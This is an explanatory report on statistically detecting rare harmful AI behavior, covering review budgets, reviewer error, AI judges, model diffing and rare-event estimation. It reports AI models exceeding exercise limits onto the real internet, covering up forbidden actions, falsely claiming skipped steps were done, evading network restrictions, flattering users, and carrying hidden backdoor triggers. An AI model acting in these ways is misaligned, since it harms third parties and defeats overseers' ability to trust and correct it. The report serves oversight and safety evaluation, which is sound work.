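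Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never run a test using a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the environment was real. The company has since added such tests but expects that other gaps remain.

### Why these counts are not a harm rate

The number of incidents divided by the number of transcripts depends almost entirely on which transcripts are included, so it isn't a reliable measure of how often Claude does such things.

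| Transcripts | Runs with serious unauthorized actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wider search, several models | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic's July review, several models | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| A British government test of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 | 82% of 150 | 4 in 5 |

The British figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine runs and affected real people and organizations.

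The rates differ so much because the harmful behavior depends on the situation. It occurred when models were trying to break into a network, the task was very difficult or impossible to complete as intended, and they could reach the real internet. Nearly all of the British runs and simulated runs put the model in this situation, but most of the 481 million transcripts probably did not. A developer could make the rate in the first row ten times lower by adding harmless transcripts until the total was ten times as large, without making any model safer.

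Neither the highest nor the lowest figure describes ordinary use. The models in these tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products, and Anthropic found that those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. In Anthropic's simulation, an automated tester was also trying to provoke harmful actions. But users give agents many tasks that no test includes, and some of those tasks may lead to similar behavior.

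The seven runs are not independent, either. Four repeated the same exercise and attacked the same target, and one outside partner built the exercises for all seven.

A developer would need to know both how often the dangerous situation arises and how often the model then acts harmfully to estimate how often the harm occurs in use. In the invented relationship-advice case, these rates were one in 40,000 and four in five. For Mythos 5, Anthropic has a rough figure for how often the model acts harmfully in the dangerous situation, but says it does not know how often that situation arises in use.

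### Cover-ups too rare for a short review

Anthropic had encountered rare failures earlier in the year with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. Before letting staff use an early version widely, the company held it back for 24 hours of safety checks, which it had never done before. Teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including one in which the model replayed a week of real coding requests from employees.

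The review found some problems, such as the model's tendency to claim it had completed steps it had skipped. It found no sign of a consistent harmful goal, and Anthropic approved the model for internal use in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the most worrying behaviors appeared only after this approval. The company gives several reasons, including that the behaviors were rare, that very long work sessions were difficult to simulate, and that a deadline encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures.

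In a few cases, early versions took actions they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide them. One version obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that it should not submit an answer that looked too accurate. Anthropic puts the rate of such behavior at fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. It also reports that automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool.

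The two rates do not contradict each other, because they have different units and cover different work. Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in settings that offer more opportunity for a cover-up. Both figures also exclude any cover-ups that the company did not notice.

A small group could not produce in 24 hours the roughly three million realistic work sessions needed to catch a behavior that occurs once in a million. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version, which it had trained differently with these behaviors in mind. The strength of that evidence depends on how many transcripts the monitor had read. If the final version still covered something up once in a million transcripts, a sample of 300,000 would have about a 75% chance of containing no cover-ups.

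Anthropic had an earlier warning. It had sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training and found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 1 in 2,000 training episodes. The sample was easily large enough to reveal the behavior and estimate how often it occurred in training. But the approvers needed to know what the behavior meant for a model with access to company systems, and the company says it was unclear how the misbehavior it saw in training would carry over to real use.

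Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far by nearly every measure it had, but thought the model probably also posed the greatest risk of harm from misbehavior. A more capable model can do more damage when it fails, and people give it more freedom because it usually succeeds. An approver who looked only at the falling rate of bad behavior would have missed that failures were becoming more severe.

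### Common faults that passed anyway

Sampled checks can miss even common faults. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The problem was clear after two days of use, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

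OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company approved a model update. Standard tests of the model's behavior looked good, and the small share of users who were given the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

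More data from the trial would not have helped, because it measured whether users liked the answers. People often like being agreed with, so a sycophantic model could score better than an honest one. The training had a similar flaw because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably strengthened the model's tendency to agree. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination had caused the problem.

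A small sample would have been enough if it had been checked for sycophancy. Suppose one in ten of the old version's answers was sycophantic, and two in ten of the new version's. Checking about 200 answers from each version would reveal the difference 80% of the time, and one person could read them in a few days. After the episode, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases on the basis of testers' judgment, even when the numbers look good.

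Anthropic faced a similar choice with Mythos 5. It trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of forcing its way through, and one version without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much easier to work with, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behavior. The difference in safety results was in the right direction, but the tests were too imprecise for it to outweigh the employees' clear preference.

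## What can a fixed budget of human review catch?

Claude could review the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged, but people would have needed 383 working years to read them at five minutes each. The audit budget is the number of transcripts that trusted people have time to read, and it hardly grows when models produce more text.

AI safety researchers have worked on this shortage for a decade. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces scalable oversight to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 described the problem of using limited human oversight effectively when training AI. In one of their examples, the owner of an office-cleaning robot could judge its work well by inspecting it for a few hours, but doesn't have time to do that after every cleaning. The robot's training therefore has to rely on quick signs, such as whether any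 dirt is visible, and the robot might learn to hide the mess under a rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few careful judgments with many quick ones, and most ways of spending an audit budget do this. Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its developer, also assume that trusted people can check only a small part of the model's work.

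### Random or ranked review

Suppose a candidate model has produced one million transcripts and the budget is 1,000 reviews, or about two weeks of one person's time. If only one transcript is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including it.

The developer could instead use a screen, a program that scores every transcript for signs of harm, and have people read the 1,000 with the highest scores. If the screen puts 80% of known harms in the top 1,000, people will see the harmful transcript 80% of the time, 800 times as often as with a random sample of the same size. But the scores are only estimates of harm, whereas an auditor knows the size of an invoice before choosing whether to check it.

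The 80% figure must come from a test on known harms. Typically the developer plants harmful transcripts among ordinary ones and counts how many reach the top. The result is weak evidence of how well the screen would catch a harm that nobody thought to plant. If an unfamiliar harm is unrelated to the signs the screen detects, a transcript containing it has the same 0.1% chance of reaching the top as any other. An approver who thinks the harm is equally likely to be familiar or unfamiliar should expect a 40% chance of finding it.

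Ranking transcripts for review can also catch fewer harms than choosing them at random. A screen that treats reassuring text as evidence of safety, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5, will rank some harmful transcripts below ordinary ones. In the hypothetical relationship-advice case, a screen built to find threats and weapons would probably give the dangerous answer a very low score because the answer is calm and considerate.

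### Why part of the budget should stay random

A developer who reads only the top-ranked transcripts never finds out what is in the lower-ranked ones. If reviewers instead read the top 800, plus 200 drawn at random from the other 999,200, they would catch fewer of the known harms. The top 800 would still contain at least 64% of them, provided the screen places harms at least as densely near the top of its ranking as further down.

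In return, the developer can estimate how much harm the screen misses. Suppose people find 30 harmful transcripts among the top 800 and one among the random 200. Each random transcript stands for about 5,000 others, so the best estimate is that the screen missed about 5,000 harmful transcripts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 130 to 27,500, but even its low end is above 30, so the screen almost certainly misses more harmful transcripts than it finds. The developer can also study the one random find, adjust the screen to recognize similar cases, and run it again on the whole million.

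Finding no harm in the random part is much less informative. By the rule of three, 200 clean transcripts are compatible with a harm rate of up to 1.5%, or 15,000 harmful transcripts in the million. The random part can reveal a common fault that the screen wasn't built to find, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. But if only ten of the remaining transcripts are harmful, the random part has a 0.2% chance of including any of them.

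*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar choice in SNAP, the American food assistance program. In one version, people review only the cases that an AI system flags. In the other, they also do ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases. When the AI flags 60% of detectable errors instead of 100%, the number of jurisdictions reaching the target falls from 21 to 17 if people review only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also do ordinary reviews. The percentages are assumptions, but the results illustrate how ordinary reviews reduce dependence on the AI.

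### Missed harms and false alarms

These calculations assume that people recognize every harmful transcript they read. Reviewer sensitivity, s, is the probability that they do. If a share p of transcripts is harmful, a random transcript is both harmful and recognized with probability ps, so the rule of three becomes

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p\,s}$$

If one transcript in a million is harmful, a reviewer who recognizes 70% of the harmful transcripts they read must read about 4.3 million to have the same chance of catching one as a perfect reviewer reading three million. In a finite batch, extra reading cannot make up for poor sensitivity. The same reviewer could read all 10,000 proposed edits and still miss the only bad one 30% of the time. A second reviewer with the same sensitivity would reduce this to 9%, but only if their mistakes were independent.

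When people check only what a screen flags, the share of all errors they correct is the share the screen flags multiplied by the share of flagged errors they correct. Under the SNAP simulation's standard assumptions, the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and people correct 80% of those, so together they correct 64% of detectable errors.

The false alarm rate, f, is the probability that a reviewer flags a harmless case. It hardly matters when harm is common, but it dominates the work when harm is rare. Among one million transcripts with a harm rate of one in a million, a reviewer with a false alarm rate of 0.1% will raise about 1,000 false alarms for a single real case. The share of flags that are real is

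$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

With a sensitivity of 80%, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. The false alarms alone would use up the whole budget of 1,000 reviews.

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, an automated reviewer would flag only about 3,000 of three million transcripts. People could check those in 250 hours, while reading all three million would take 250,000 hours.

### Correcting for a reviewer's errors

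A developer who knows how often a reviewer errs can try to work back from the share of flagged transcripts to the true harm rate. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI reviewers. The flagged share, a, consists of recognized harms and false alarms:

$$a = ps + (1-p)f$$

Solving for the harm rate gives

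$$p = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

If a reviewer catches 80% of harmful transcripts, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and flags 8% of all transcripts, the estimated harm rate is (8% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 4%.

The correction is unreliable when the harm rate is much smaller than the uncertainty in the false positive rate, f. Suppose the developer tests an automated reviewer on 10,000 transcripts known to be harmless, and it flags ten. The best estimate of f is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The reviewer then flags 0.1% of a million new transcripts. The corrected harm rate is zero if f is 0.1%. It is about 650 in a million if f is at the lower end of the interval and sensitivity is 80%, and negative if f is at the upper end. The developer would need about a billion transcripts known to be harmless to measure f with a standard error of one in a million.

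Researchers usually replace a negative corrected rate with zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judging whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%). The researchers therefore set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model matched less than 3.2% of pairs. In a safety check, a zero obtained this way would mean only that any real cases could not be distinguished from false alarms. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the reviewer barely distinguishes harmful cases from harmless ones, because s − f is then close to zero.

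The formula is of no use if the check flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. This was partly because the gate was designed to respond only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In a set of 220 conversations, an AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not use these notes.

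The correction also assumes that the reviewer is as sensitive in real use as in the test. A developer usually measures sensitivity on a set with many harmful cases, because measuring it on a realistic set would take too long. People miss a larger share of harmful cases when those cases are rare.

### How often people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. If transcript reviewers' sensitivity dropped by the same amount, the sample required for a harm rate of one in a million would rise from 3.2 million transcripts to 4.3 million.

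Haste may be part of the cause. In a 2007 experiment with 20 people, Fleck and Mitroff found that misses rose from 10% to 31% as the share of pictures containing a tool fell from 50% to 2% (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer, and they missed only 10% at the lower rate. They had often noticed the tool just after answering that there wasn't one. These participants took less than three seconds per picture, on average, so allowing corrections may not help someone who spends five minutes on a transcript.

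Experts with more time also miss rare targets. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of all the cases had cancer, and the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible enough for all six to find in the laboratory.

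Targets far rarer than 1% are harder to study because an experiment needs so many trials. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If a screen sends reviewers 1,000 transcripts and one is harmful, the harm rate among them is 0.1%. If the screen has an 80% chance of sending the harmful transcript and reviewers have a 27% chance of recognizing it when they see it, the overall chance of catching it is 22%.

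*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was easy. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large overall effect. When targets were rare, people were about as good at telling them from other items, but they required stronger evidence before reporting one. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, since small studies reported the largest effects. The effect was also stronger in experiments where people learned after each answer whether they were right, which happens in few real jobs.

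Nearly all of this research uses pictures, and reading a transcript requires more judgment. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include milder cases in it. A reviewer who rarely sees a harmful answer might therefore start to flag merely clumsy ones, which would raise the false alarm rate instead of lowering sensitivity. Finding out which effect is stronger for transcripts would require testing the reviewers.

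Planting known harmful transcripts in the reviewers' queue would provide that test and might also keep them alert. Airports in many countries already insert false images of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a rare letter T among Ls. Adding trials with a known T, followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the real ones. But when they had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter had been planted. Planted transcripts could therefore make reviewers better at spotting the kinds of harm that were planted but do little for other kinds. They also use up some of the review budget, and fifty would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% only to within about 11 percentage points.

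### Do AI reviewers remove the need to sample?

An AI reviewer can read every transcript in a pool. Whether this lets developers stop sampling depends on the reviewer's sensitivity and false alarm rate, which recent studies have measured by planting errors.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested how well six open models judge AI agents' work in a simulated hospital system. Ghafouri took records of correct work and made 416 altered copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped blood test. The table gives the models' results when they could see the agent's full record, including its actions and the data it received. The last column shows how long people would need to check every record the models flagged, at five minutes each, for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful case if one case in a million were harmful.

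| AI reviewer | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Working years to check the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 7 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 19 |

All of these are far better than the 125 working years that people would need without help. The most sensitive model is among the worst choices because its false alarms would take so long to check. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would reduce the work to about two months. The best models available in late 2026 are well ahead of these six and might come closer to that.

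Evidence on severe errors is thin because only 12 of the errors Ghafouri tested were in the most severe class. Nine of those were wrong doses, which the models generally caught easily. Five models caught all 12, while MedGemma, which has extra medical training, missed four. Even a perfect score on 12 cases is compatible with missing up to 22% of such errors. The models were weakest when an agent misreported a clinical value, catching 49% of those errors on average. In nine of the 40 mistaken "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri read, the model had pointed out the contradiction but still called the record safe.

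Stronger models also miss many planted errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake.

A panel of reviewers looks more useful in Litvak's results than in Ghafouri's. Litvak counted every catch but did not measure false alarms, which also accumulate as reviewers are added. Ghafouri used a measure that subtracts false alarms. The best single model scored 0.81 on it, and all six together scored only about 0.85 because their mistakes largely overlapped.

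*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes five kinds of remedy for AI judges that overlook omissions in clinical notes, including reworded instructions and repeated votes. None made the judges reliable enough to use on single notes. People are not necessarily better at finding omissions. In an experiment the paper cites, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or false statements.

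The AI judges' accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that they recognized explicit harms such as violence fairly well but were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on attacks and models unlike those in their training. Half of the answers in its test sets were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one comparison, a widely used judge correctly classified 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's sensitivity will be the same on the candidate model as on the reference model.

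Some judges miss few violations but raise many false alarms. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed two violations in one set of answers and raised 112 false alarms. In *UDHRBench* (2026), three other judges missed human rights violations more often than they raised false alarms. A judge in *DART* (2026) fell between these two patterns, catching 82 of the 102 cases that people had identified as harmful and flagging 15 of the 98 others.

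An AI reviewer may also show a version of the low-prevalence effect. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had a model check figures in business briefs. When told the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. The cause was a false statement in its instructions, and the experiment covered only one model. Still, a developer who tells an AI reviewer that nearly all transcripts are harmless may get less careful reading.

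AI reviewers can replace human sampling only for harms that the developer already knows they recognize. They can search a million transcripts for those harms and give people a much shorter list to check. For unfamiliar harms, people still have to sample the transcripts that the AI reviewers passed. To show that fewer than one in a million of those transcripts is harmful, people would have to read three million of them and find no harm.

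## Can testing be aimed at rare failures?

A developer who can't read three million ordinary transcripts can alter the model so that it fails more often, or look for signs that an answer came close to failing. Researchers use these methods to discover unsuspected harmful behaviors and to estimate how often known ones occur. Discovery has to come first, because nobody can estimate the rate of a behavior they haven't thought of.

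A harm can be rare because the model seldom gives a harmful answer to an everyday question, or because the situation that provokes a harmful answer seldom comes up. In the invented relationship-advice case, the situation is rare. Few users are planning to leave a violent partner, but the candidate model gives most of them dangerous advice. Most of the methods below start from prompts the developer already has, so they are better at finding rare answers than rare situations.

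### Amplifying what retraining changed

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. In 2025, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath proposed a way to exaggerate the effect of retraining on these scores, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The models from before and after retraining read the same text, and the developer combines their logits:

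$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

The number α sets how strong the exaggeration is. The developer draws the next token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the following token.

Adding to a logit multiplies the token's odds. Suppose an answer turns harmful at a single token, and retraining raised the odds of that token from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Amplification with α = 1 applies the same tenfold increase again, which gives 1 in 1,000, and α = 2 gives 1 in 100. In a longer answer, small increases at many tokens can compound.

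Goodfire tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, after retraining it on a mixture of good and bad medical advice. Training on bad advice in one field can make a model behave badly in others. When 5% of the medical advice was bad, the retrained model gave a harmful answer to a question about an unhappy marriage once in 10,000 attempts. With α = 0.3, it did so once in 30. A reviewer who reads 100 amplified answers has a 97% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, compared with 1% for 100 ordinary answers.

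Amplification can also give an early warning. Goodfire studied another small model, OLMo 2 1B, during a stage of reinforcement learning. Before this stage, the model refused all 50,000 times it was asked to say something hurtful. Afterwards, it complied once in 100 attempts. When 5% of the training was complete, ordinary sampling found no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied once in 25 attempts. A developer could have stopped the training at that point.

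The amplified rate of 1 in 30 depends on α, which the developer chooses, and on how much retraining changed the behavior, so it does not estimate how often users would see the harm. Suppose retraining raised one harm from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and another from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a million. If each depends on a single token, both will appear about once in 100 answers when α = 1, even though the first is a hundred times as common in the candidate model. Amplification would not raise the rate of a harm that was equally common before and after retraining. Goodfire describes amplification as a tool for detecting behaviors and warns that it would overestimate their frequency.

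The developer also has to find a workable α. Goodfire used 0.3, 1 and 20 in its three experiments because the size of the change in logits differed among them. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent.

A tester who has thought of the right prompt doesn't need amplification to find the dangerous relationship advice, but amplification might still provide a clue if the tester has only tried other prompts. In its third experiment, Goodfire used a model trained to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a secret trigger appeared. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. Goodfire notes that a perfectly trained model would never have used the phrase without the trigger, so this one was easier to catch. In the relationship case, an amplified candidate might similarly urge people in ordinary quarrels to be patient, so insistently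 that a reviewer wonders who shouldn't be given that advice.

### Comparing the two models directly

Some changes are so slight that amplifying them enough to detect makes the text incoherent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not generating text. It runs the original and retrained models over ordinary web pages and records, at each position, the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after retraining. The tokens that appear most often in these lists indicate what the model has learned. About 1,000 passages with 30 positions each are enough.

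Kocher and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. The resulting list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" was near the top, and one of the beliefs was that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Other matches would be less useful to someone who didn't already know the beliefs, such as "math", which they link to a belief about reassuring users that math can be difficult. The results also depended on the choice of text. Words for colors appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text, and the related belief concerned answers in Spanish.

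Another of their tests used a model trained on false facts about baking and programming. One group of words consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. An auditor who investigated them would have learned nothing about how the model behaves toward users.

Anthropic's "diff" tool instead breaks the models' internal activity into features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Earlier tools of this kind tended to force a match between features of the two models, even when a feature existed in only one of them. The new tool reserves space for features unique to each model. Researchers then strengthen or suppress a unique feature and check whether the model's answers change.

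In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the tool found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in all five runs of the comparison. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and strengthening it produced propaganda. In Llama, the tool found a feature for American exceptionalism in four of five runs, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

These examples come from the thousands of differences the tool flagged. At five minutes each, checking 3,000 of them would take 250 hours. The researchers compared models from different companies, which probably differ more than two versions of one model do. Anthropic suggests that the tool might have flagged the sycophancy in GPT-4o before release, but as of March 2026 it had not applied the tool to frontier models.

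Outside testers usually have only a model's outputs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers from pairs of models to the same 1,000 real user prompts. A language model described how each pair of answers differed. The researchers then grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses and tested these on 500 new prompts. One model had been trained on risky financial advice, and the method correctly detected that this model gave unethical or dangerous advice, a difference that appeared on 3.4% of the new prompts.

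The method failed on a model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. This assumption never showed up in the answers, so comparing them could not have revealed it. The method did detect real side effects of the training, as the model gave shorter, less detailed answers and made more factual errors. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, their main findings were about style, such as a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. A sample of 1,000 prompts is also far too small to reveal very rare harms.

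How the developer trained the behavior can matter as much as the comparison method. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two new methods on 56 models with implanted behaviors that the models had learned not to admit. One, which examines changes in the weights, did much better than earlier methods when the behavior came from training on documents, but little better than the baseline when it came from training on transcripts. Developers use both kinds of data, so an approver should be cautious about a method tested on only one.

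### Estimating a rate from an unsafe copy

Once testers have found a harmful behavior and can describe it, they can try to estimate its rate. With importance sampling, they draw answers from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model and correct for how the copy differs from the original.

Let p(x) be the probability that the candidate model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe copy gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The candidate's harm rate is the total probability of all harmful answers, and multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

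$$P = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the unsafe copy, with each harmful answer weighted by p(x)/q(x). A tester can therefore estimate it by drawing n answers from the copy, adding up the weights of the harmful ones, and dividing by n.

Suppose only two answers are possible, one harmful and one harmless. The candidate gives the harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe copy gives it half the time. Each harmful answer from the copy has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Out of 1,000 answers from the copy, about 500 will be harmful, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is 1 in 10,000. Its typical random error is about 3%. Direct sampling would need ten million answers from the candidate to be that precise.

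Real gains are smaller because a model can phrase a harmful answer in countless ways. Angell and colleagues make their unsafe copies by steering. They record a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of that difference to the activity while the model writes. They can also blend the steered model with the original, or switch to the original after a few tokens, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme. They find the best settings with a trial run on some of the prompts.

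The method matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples per prompt while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, far too few for direct sampling. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and helped most when these were rare.

Each estimate applies to a single prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading prejudice, the chance that the small model Phi-4 would comply was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one version of a question may be a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of users ask it in their own words.

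Importance sampling does not correct the judge's mistakes either. In the two-answer example, each harmless answer has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one of the 500 harmless answers, the estimate rises by 2/1,000, which is twenty times the true harm rate. Drawing answers from an unsafe copy reduces the number of answers to judge, but the false alarm rate still has to be far below the harm rate.

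### When the copy fails in a different way

An unsafe copy can fail often and still give a bad estimate. Suppose the candidate has two kinds of harmful answer, A and B, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The copy gives A almost half the time but B only once in 10,000. In a sample of 1,000 answers from the copy, B has a 90% chance of never appearing, in which case the estimate is half the true rate. If B appears once, its weight of 0.5 raises the estimate to 5.5 times the true rate.

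Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express both requirements in one formula. If the copy fails with probability r, the variance of an estimate from N samples is

$$\text{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{P^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the copy fails more often. The χ² in the second term measures how much the copy's mix of failures differs from the candidate's. It is zero if the copy makes every kind of failure more common by the same factor. With A and B, the second term is about 2,500, and the typical error from 1,000 samples is about 160% of the true rate. Directly sampling the candidate the same number of times would give an error of about 320%, so a copy that fails 5,000 times as often as the candidate only halves the error.

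Testers may not notice that B is missing, because the weights of the answers they did collect look normal. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by training the unsafe copy gradually, rewarding it for moving toward the failure and penalizing it for straying from the original model's probabilities. Their method estimated rates as low as 1 in a billion. In the simplest setting, it was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, with training included. But the models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the events, such as particular tokens appearing in the output, were simple enough that their true rates could be calculated independently. It is unknown whether the method can handle something as hard to define as dangerous advice.

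Whether an estimate is too high or too low also matters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested estimators on models with one to four layers. Methods that search for inputs that cause the rare event sometimes found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Which of the other methods did best depended on how heavily Parulekar and Liu penalized each kind of error, and a method that tended to overestimate did best when they penalized underestimates heavily. For a severe harm, an approver should probably prefer such a method, since an overestimate leads to more testing and an underestimate leads to a false acceptance.

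### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer may have a sample of users' prompts, but not the much larger number users will send after release. Extreme-value theory extrapolates from the largest values observed so far. Engineers use it to estimate the height of the worst flood in a century.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies it to each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behavior. This probability can be informative even if the model never misbehaves in the test, because a prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm came closer to causing it than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

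Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For the riskiest prompts, Jones and colleagues found that

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Under the formula, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, to 4.5 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then cause harm about once in 2,400 attempts, although the riskiest of the 1,000 tested prompts did so only once in a million.

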